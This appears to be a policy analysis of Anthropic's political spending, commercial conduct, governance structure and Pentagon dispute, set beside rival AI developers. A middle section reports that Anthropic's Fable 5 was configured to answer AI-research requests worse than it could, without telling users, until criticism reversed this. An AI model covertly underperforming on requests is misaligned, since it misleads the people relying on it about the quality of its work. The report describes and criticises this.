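| Google | – | $2.9 million |
| Meta | – | $7.1 million |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company also spent at least $90,000 in California over a year on policies that favour building data centres.

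Anthropic's filing for the first quarter lists export controls, national security, energy, permitting, military procurement and its own "acceptable use policy", the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wants stricter safety laws, but it was also lobbying for electricity and for its own contracts. OpenAI's filing lists copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Filings list topics but not positions (see "Checking political and commercial conduct"), so we can't tell from them what share of the money went on safety.

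### The midterm elections

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a political network that wants light federal regulation instead of state laws, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network's largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network has one committee for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that can advertise without naming its donors. Its first advertisement for a candidate, a Texas Republican, didn't mention AI directly, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches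 first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who want more regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and more later. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group eventually raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta put $65 million into its own political committees and, unusually, got $25 million back before the election.

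The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary in June. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly about the part their president, Brockman, played in the fight that he withdrew a second donation of $25 million.

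By November AI had become unpopular, and both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. An analysis by The Intercept, which HR NEWS relays, found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. When NDTV Profit reported the results, two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
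|---|---|---|
| Spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its network also spent at least $4.1 million on a losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Musk spent far more than either network, with more than $445 million going to the elections as a whole.

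Anthropic's donations do better on the cost test than most of its lobbying. It paid to elect people who intend to regulate it, while the president of its main rival paid to defeat one of them. But Anthropic used the same method as its opponents, and the money may make politicians grateful to it as well as lead to regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Even if she does Anthropic no favours, it is a problem that someone who will help write the rules for the company might not have been re-elected without its money.

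### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for a largely automated cyberattack. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* summarises his view that such companies use dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence.

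The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly to keep competitors out. Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that such rules do best when they also have sincere supporters. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which pleased both Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers could sell alcohol illegally while the shops were shut. Anthropic's critics are in effect accusing it of being both a sincere supporter of regulation and a company that stands to profit from it.

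Regulation mostly hurts small companies through fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in revenue, but 0.02 per cent for a company with $50 billion. Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and the record supports him. Most of SB 53's duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, where a $10 million cost is less than 2 per cent. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either have AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to choose those limits.

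The exemption doesn't resolve LeCun's complaint, because Meta and Alibaba are far above its threshold. The framework doesn't single out open models, but it would let an agency act when a model is too dangerous even with its safeguards working. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so its developer would find that standard much harder to meet. If the danger is real, that may be what the public needs, but it would also suit Anthropic. LeCun worked for Meta, which had the opposite interest, so the motives on either side don't show whether the standard is justified.

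The critics of October 2026 thought Anthropic's bill contained too little regulation, whereas Sacks had alleged that the company wanted too much. Both complaints would make sense if Anthropic wanted rules that it could comfortably meet and that nobody could easily use to stop it. Its requests fit that description quite well. In 2024 it asked California not to punish developers before a harm occurred, and ended up with an exception for imminent threats. It then endorsed a law that mainly required disclosure, and in 2026 its own bill again made the government wait until a harm was imminent.

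However, a purely self-interested company would probably have kept quiet about the moratorium, because Anthropic's position brought it powerful enemies and few customers. Such a company also wouldn't have needed to propose any power to block models, or to fund candidates likely to want a stronger one. Anthropic has been more willing than OpenAI, Google and Meta to accept binding rules and to defend the right of states to make them, and it has continued to support export controls. It has behaved much more like them on the question of who may interrupt its business, and its first explanation of an embarrassing failure was no more candid than one would expect from an ordinary company.

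Anthropic's leaders could easily have produced this record while acting sincerely. If they believe they judge risks better than officials do, they will welcome laws that require disclosure from rivals and resist laws that let officials overrule Anthropic. Senators can therefore give Anthropic's testimony some extra weight when it argues for disclosure or against a moratorium, but they should get their advice from others on shutdown powers, preemption and the choice of auditors.

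## The record in dealings with customers, rivals and investors

Legislators can get a second opinion on a bill, but businesses that use an AI model mostly have to accept the terms its developer sets. Anthropic has changed its terms several times in the name of safety, and some of the changes could also have helped it commercially. (Its military sales raise a further question about who gives the orders; see "Who can overrule the executives".)

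### When safety and profit coincide

A costly sacrifice is evidence about a company's motives because greed explains it badly. That reasoning doesn't help when a safety measure also makes money. A café that forbids customers to bring their own food may be worried about allergies, or it may want to sell more sandwiches, and quite possibly both. An outsider can still learn something by asking:

- *Did the company tell the people affected?* A café worried about allergies has every reason to put up a sign. A developer may need to hide how a filter works, but it can usually admit that the filter exists.
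- *Would a less profitable measure have protected people as well?* The café could have banned only nuts.
- *What did the company do when people objected?* If it gave up the profitable part of the measure and kept the protective part, safety looks more like the real reason.

The question about less profitable measures needs some care. Suppose a developer chooses measure A over measure B. A earns it Δ*π* more a year, but B would prevent Δ*s* more serious incidents. If the developer values avoiding an incident at *w*, it will choose A only when

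*w*Δ*s* < Δ*π*.

If option B would have prevented two more incidents a year than option A, at a cost of $40 million, a developer that chose A values avoiding an incident at less than $20 million. If the two were equally safe, even a highly principled company might choose the more profitable one, and doing so wouldn't show bad faith. But the company couldn't give safety as its reason for preferring A.

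### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also published a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit how well the model helped with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could, and users wouldn't know when this was happening. By contrast, when users asked sensitive questions about biology or hacking, they saw a notice that a less capable model had taken over.

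Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping developers whose models were as risky as its own but less well protected. It admitted it wasn't sure how severe these risks were. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and enforcing the ban through the model would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

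Stratechery quotes the original paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. In it, the company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected would be much higher. If they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limits would apply to roughly 30 per cent of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, which seems more likely for AI researchers, the share would be about 3 per cent. Because users would see no notice, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited it.

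Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported furious complaints from people who disagree about much else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that developers use safety to excuse monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would also hold back people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

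In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even if they were annoying. He asked why it hadn't used the same kind of filter for AI research, and took the difference as a sign that the AI research measure was mainly meant to protect Anthropic's lead.

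Anthropic backed down the next day. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, an older model. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation for hiding the safeguard in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust, because people can probe it for weak points. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly, which let it release the model sooner and interrupt fewer innocent requests.

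This is a plausible engineering reason, and it isn't purely commercial, since a rival could also learn to evade a visible filter. But it is partly about speed, because Anthropic could have used a visible filter from the start if it had accepted more false alarms or a later release. It announced one within two days. Safety therefore doesn't explain the secrecy very well.

Anthropic's disclosure is harder to judge. Its critics learned about the hidden limits from Anthropic itself, on the day of the release, and a company planning a deception wouldn't normally publish it. But very few customers read a long system card, and the people affected would have had no warning when the limits applied to them. Some customers were already suspicious because developers had complained earlier in the year that Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that made it worse.

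The apology covered only the secrecy. Anthropic still restricts what competitors can do with its best model, and Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the hidden limits a serious mistake but argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, whether it fears careless rivals or simply wants to beat them. That is fair, since few companies would feel obliged to help their competitors. But a company that relies on this defence is claiming an ordinary commercial right and shouldn't get extra credit for safety.

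The restriction also doesn't fully fit Anthropic's stated reason. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. If the worry is the overall pace of AI development, the market leader's research adds to it at least as much as anyone's. If the worry is careless developers, Anthropic could have exempted careful ones. It was already setting up a scheme to let vetted biologists past its biological filters, and a similar scheme for AI developers with strong safeguards would have suited its stated purpose better, though it would have narrowed Anthropic's lead somewhat.

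A heading in the revised system card refers to the original limits as "competitive use safeguards". This may only refer to the ban on competing models in the terms of service, so it is weak evidence of a commercial motive. The evidence indicates that Anthropic was probably sincere about the danger but chose a response that protected its own position more than the danger required. It doesn't support Thompson's stronger claim that the episode proves Anthropic wants nobody else at the frontier (see "The objection that such trust puts decisive power in a few hands").

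### Thirty days of customers' data

Anthropic introduced another rule with Fable 5 and the restricted version, Mythos 5. It would keep all customers' prompts and the models' responses for at least 30 days. Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that the new rule overrode those agreements and that they couldn't opt out. Their only alternative was to keep using older models on the old terms. Anthropic would normally delete the data automatically, but according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, if its safety systems flagged material, it could keep that material for up to two years.

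Anthropic's reason was that a skilled attacker can divide a job into many requests that each look harmless. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are 1.5 times as likely as other customers to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the sender is an attacker from 0.01 to 0.015 per cent, which is too low to act on. But if an account sends 20 of them, and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The chance is then roughly 25 per cent, high enough to justify an investigation. A system that deletes each request before reading the next cannot combine the evidence in this way.

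The data could also be valuable to Anthropic. Developers improve their models with records of real use, and AI companies would like their models to learn the work that banks and law firms do. Anthropic said it wouldn't train on the data. Thompson noted that the company offered no guarantee, such as storing the data with a third party, and predicted that it would start using the data if few customers quit.

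Customers objected to the data retention rule. The Verge reported, according to Reuters, that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, guessed that Anthropic would change its position "because they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

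On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a competing approach. OpenAI agreed that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, but thought it could detect such misuse without keeping customers' data. The system would instead send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, so the announcement didn't prove that it worked.

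Anthropic announced its own alternative about two weeks later. Customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will search the data for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff will investigate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design the system. It also repeats that the company has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

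The retention rule does better on the test than the limits on AI research. Anthropic announced the rule openly, and it cost the company sales, which is hard to explain if Anthropic only wanted money. A company that secretly wanted training data might have accepted those losses for a while, but it would have been reluctant to let its largest customers encrypt the data with their own keys. When Anthropic backed down on retention, it gave up the commercially valuable part and kept the monitoring, whereas with the limits on AI research it gave up the secrecy and kept the part that hindered its competitors.

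But Anthropic also compromised on safety here. It had argued that effective detection requires keeping data for a meaningful period, but until the new system is ready, it lets eligible customers use its Fable models with no data retention. These customers are mostly established businesses, which are unlikely to plan cyberattacks, but one of Anthropic's main reasons for the retention rule was that criminals steal such businesses' passwords. Its real-time filters still apply, and it can withdraw the exemption, but the company decided that the extra protection was worth less than the business it was losing. It announced the change alongside a price cut in *Made with Fable 5.1* and presented it as a response to customers' feedback.

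Customers without an exemption are still under the original rule. On 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default for every Fable and Mythos model. Small businesses therefore rely on Anthropic's promise about training, while large ones will soon be able to use security controls of their own.

### The pirated books

Some of Anthropic's commercial conduct had no safety reason. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each.

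Judge William Alsup had ruled that June that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright. But he found that this didn't excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library. He wrote that the company could have bought books but preferred to steal them, and quoted Amodei's phrase about avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated copies. American law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each work when the copying is wilful, so the company faced damages of between about $360 million and $72 billion.

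The case is relevant to whether trust in Anthropic on safety should extend to its business conduct, because the same people were responsible for both. One of the founders downloaded pirated books in early 2021, within months of leaving OpenAI over its attitude to safety. The company was still small, with no public shareholders and no product to sell, so commercial pressure is a poor excuse. Its leaders may not have seen copying books as wrong in the way that releasing a dangerous model would be.

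Downloading pirated books doesn't distinguish Anthropic very well from its competitors. Court filings in a separate case showed that Meta's engineers had also downloaded books from a pirate library. If the most careful developer treated authors about as badly as the less careful ones did, its care about safety didn't help predict how it would treat them.

### What Anthropic told investors

In 2026 Anthropic was warning the public about self-improving AI. It was also calling for an international mechanism to slow frontier development while it prepared for a possible listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Its prospectus then presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.

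Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same prospectus. That warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies have a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong (see "Checking political and commercial conduct"). But Anthropic's leaders had been giving similar warnings for years, when they had no legal obligation to.

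The statements are also logically compatible, since a process can be both profitable and dangerous. A mining company could truthfully tell its shareholders that a new explosive will double output and might bring down the mountain. People would then ask what the company was doing to prevent a collapse. Anthropic's answer in the prospectus, which The Straits Times quotes, is that its culture makes capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". This is true of some research, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. It is much less convincing about speed. If Claude halves the time needed to build the next model, people have half as long to test the current one, unless the company deliberately waits. Anthropic's decision in November to wait 14 days before using a new model in its research is therefore better evidence than its claim about culture.

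The prospectus describes another decision with mixed motives. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build commercially attractive image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The decision lost it some sales and spared it the problem of fake pornography. But a company that is short of chips also has a commercial reason to use them for its most profitable products, and Anthropic earns a great deal from programming tools, so it could have made the same choice without caring about safety.

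### How the other developers compare

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind concerned its own staff. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. For some, those shares were most of what they owned. Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back the shares. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

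OpenAI's terms were harsher than those in Anthropic's secret severance agreements, because OpenAI threatened to take away pay people had already earned, whereas a severance agreement normally offers extra money for signing. Both companies gave in only after outsiders made the terms public. Neither could plausibly have claimed that the terms made anyone safer.

AI developers also cut off customers who become connected to their competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a popular programming tool, after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX and xAI are both part of Musk's group of businesses, so OpenAI would have been supplying a direct competitor. OpenAI proposed a shut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare.

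Anthropic had done much the same a year earlier to Windsurf, another programming tool, which OpenAI was then reported to be buying. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice before losing most of its direct access to Claude. Anthropic cited a shortage of computing power, but its co-founder Jared Kaplan also said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The company with the stronger safety reputation thus gave its customer less notice, which is the one part of their conduct that is easy to measure. Neither company had promised to supply a competitor's subsidiary indefinitely, so both were bargaining hard rather than breaking trust. A business that depends on one developer's model should still expect either company to cut off its access in such a dispute.

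In Meta's largest recent case, The Straits Times reports, the company agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had for years resisted shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. The maximum is twelve times what Anthropic paid for the books, though Meta is a much older and larger business with billions of users. Meta also has one of the worst safety grades of the five developers. Protecting children from a company's products is part of safety, so the settlement is evidence about whether Meta deserves its poor reputation, not about whether careless companies also treat the public badly in other ways.

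A handful of companies cannot establish a correlation between care about safety and good commercial conduct. We would first have to rank their conduct, and there is no agreed way to decide whether pirating books is worse than threatening to take an employee's shares. Even if we could rank five companies perfectly, and safety and commercial conduct were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 24 chance (5 of the 120 possible orders) that the two rankings matched exactly or had only two adjacent companies swapped. Researchers would need about 146 companies for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the 0.23 between different tests of children's honesty.

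## Who can overrule the executives

A developer's past conduct does not reliably predict what it will do next, so people who rely on the developer also need to know who could stop it. At Anthropic, a director, a trustee, a shareholder or the government might be able to. The company's prospectus is the best evidence so far of what people inside the company can do to stop it.

### Five classes of share

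In most companies each share carries one vote, so anyone who owns more than half the shares controls the company. Anthropic has separated ownership from control. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
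| F | The founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes decide shareholder proposals and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the single Class F share, according to India's *Financial Express*. Any four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder, and the four don't have to include Dario Amodei. If the founders can't produce a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). With seven founders, this would require someone to abstain, but if one left, a 3–3 split would let the Class A holders decide.

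Anthropic's founders control much more of the company than they own. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares in their names, including some options. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. The founders therefore own at most about 13 per cent, and will own less than 3 per cent once they give away what they pledged.

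Political scientists prefer to measure a voter's power by how often her vote could change the result. By this measure, public shareholders have no power as long as the founders can produce a majority, even with up to 49.9 per cent of the general votes. Each of the seven founders has considerable power. If the other six voted at random, they would split evenly in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, so the seventh would decide about 31 per cent of votes.

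Shareholders can still sell their shares or sue. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance investors' interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If the company is listed, anyone who owns $2 million of its shares may ask a court to enforce that duty. But judges won't second-guess an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have made it. People who own no shares can't bring such a case, even if the company's models have harmed them.

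### The trust's four directors

Anthropic explained in 2023 that the law on public benefit corporations permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. The trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who serves. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, is a member.

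The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes effectively decide the other three seats. Dario Amodei holds one of these, and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, holds another.

Nasdaq counts a company as "controlled" when one holder has more than half the votes for its directors, and excuses it from some independence rules. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. KSL, a Utah news site, reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Its audit and compensation committees remain fully independent. The exemption doesn't let her choose the trust's directors, but it's odd that a company can use a trust created to supervise its executives to justify putting one of them on the nominating committee.

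Critics doubted for years that the trust had any real power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a plan in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. But the trust was slow to fill seats, and two early members who knew a good deal about AI risk left without prompt replacements. Investors could also abolish the arrangement if enough of them agreed, as Fortune (2026) noted before the listing. One critic imagined an activist fund buying enough shares to reach the threshold, replacing the managers with people who cared only about profit, and selling at a gain.

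According to the prospectus, the trust can remove the directors it elects, and its four seats are a majority of the board. Its appointees first held a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The activist's plan would probably fail now, because outside investors can't win a general vote against the founders.

But the founders may be able to overrule the trust if the employees agree, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote on this with their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also says the trust's hold on one of its four seats is less straightforward than on the other three, and it has no majority without that seat. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for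 AI safety. The founders and their staff now seem to hold the power that critics feared outside investors would use against the trust. This guards better against greed, but it doesn't help if the founders are the problem.

### A release the chief executive wants

Suppose Amodei wants to release a model, but the woman who runs its safety tests thinks its safeguards are too weak. If she objects and he disagrees, he can release it anyway, because he is responsible for releases. She can complain to a regulator, with some protection under California's SB 53, but no regulator in the state can hold back the model.

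She then approaches the board's safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. They can question Amodei and take the matter to the full board.

The board has seven voting directors, so if the two Amodeis and the third founder-elected director want to go ahead, all four of the trust's directors have to vote for delay to stop them. If each had a 70 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all four would is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. In practice their votes wouldn't be independent, because they would talk to one another and see the same evidence, but most of that evidence would come from the executives.

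If all four agree, they can order a delay, and they can dismiss Amodei if he ignores them. Delaware boards can normally dismiss a chief executive, and press accounts of the prospectus mention no exception for him. This largely answers Samin's worry that the trust's directors might be unable to remove him.

If one of the four hesitates, the trustees can replace her. They can't stop the release directly, because they have no authority over daily management and strategy under the prospectus. They would have to agree the matter was serious enough, find a new director who shared their view, and seat that person before Thursday. The other founders might talk Amodei out of it. Any four of them could also vote him off the board when his seat was next up for election, but by then customers would have been using the model for months.

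So only four directors could realistically stop him within a week, and they would have to be unanimous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the blog itbb, considers who could delay Anthropic's next training run and rules out its customers, its suppliers and the investing public. It concedes only that a board might delay the run if it answered to something other than the share price. Anthropic's board does so more than most.

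If Amodei delayed a model and shareholders were furious about the lost sales, they couldn't dismiss him, and neither could a hostile bidder who had bought every Class A share. At the listing he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The structure protects a cautious chief executive from investors, which makes the part about business pressure fairly credible, but it does much less to protect the public from a reckless one.

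The founders' power has limits. The Straits Times reports that a founder can resign from Founder LLC or be removed for cause, and that the special share starts to lapse once only two founders or their successors remain. Shareholders would then elect directors to the seats the trust does not control, for staggered three-year terms, which would still make a takeover difficult. The trust would matter more after that, but by then Anthropic may have built the systems people worry about most.

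### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's board used such powers on 17 November 2023. At the time, a non-profit controlled the company, and no investor could outvote the non-profit's six directors. Four of them dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth little if most of the staff had left. Three of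 the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. Lawyers whom OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he became a director again in March 2024.

The directors lacked the support they needed to run the company without Altman. They had also told the staff almost nothing about what he had done. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more of the staff's support.

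Anthropic's trust would face much the same problem, because the company's employees also own valuable shares. If four directors dismissed Amodei over a release, his colleagues might leave with him and build the same model elsewhere, in which case the dismissal would achieve nothing for safety. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission, so they may be more willing than OpenAI's were to side with directors who could show them a real danger.

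Suppliers also have some power, although they have almost no votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. According to The Tech Portal, $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Salaries aside, it could pay a year of those bills without any sales. Its suppliers therefore would not make a pause of a few months impossible, though they might prevent one of several years.

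### OpenAI since 2025, Meta and xAI

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of it. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. One of its committees can stop a release on safety grounds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

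On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's foundation chooses all of the company's directors and can block a model, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven directors and can't block one. But when OpenAI's new structure began, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so they were largely supervising themselves. A commentator told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement if it got in the way of a stock-market listing. The research paper Fortune was discussing rated Anthropic's structure as the better of the two, but said Anthropic hadn't resolved the underlying tension either.

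Two elected officials negotiated OpenAI's agreement and can go to court if OpenAI breaks it, an advantage that doesn't depend on the foundation. Anthropic's founders and lawyers designed its trust without having to satisfy any elected official.

The other developers have simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of its shares, and no trust elects any of its directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have similar control over Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which gave him shares with extra votes when it listed in June 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) finds precedents for Anthropic's design in their companies and in the *New York Times*, where a family trust elects most of the directors.

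Power is therefore less concentrated at Anthropic than at Meta or xAI. Amodei needs three other founders to win a general vote and faces a board whose majority he didn't choose, while Zuckerberg needs no one else's support. But Anthropic's seven founders have worked together for years and share a view of the company's mission, so their vote is less of a check than a vote among seven strangers would be. Thompson's fear of decisive power in a few hands accurately describes who controls these companies, though it is less true of Anthropic than of most of its rivals.

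### The Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

The US government is far more powerful than any of these shareholders, and in 2026 it tried to overrule Anthropic twice.

The company had sold Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, partly through the software company Palantir. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances on those two uses, while the department wanted the models for "all lawful purposes".

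Late in February, Hegseth gave Amodei a few days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force Anthropic to supply what the department wanted. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential to it in the other. He refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

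Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. She ruled against the government on 27 August, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no articulable reason to believe that it would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

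Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. ABC reports her view that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The court delayed the ruling from taking effect, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The Pentagon is still removing Claude from its systems, but the rest of the government may use it.

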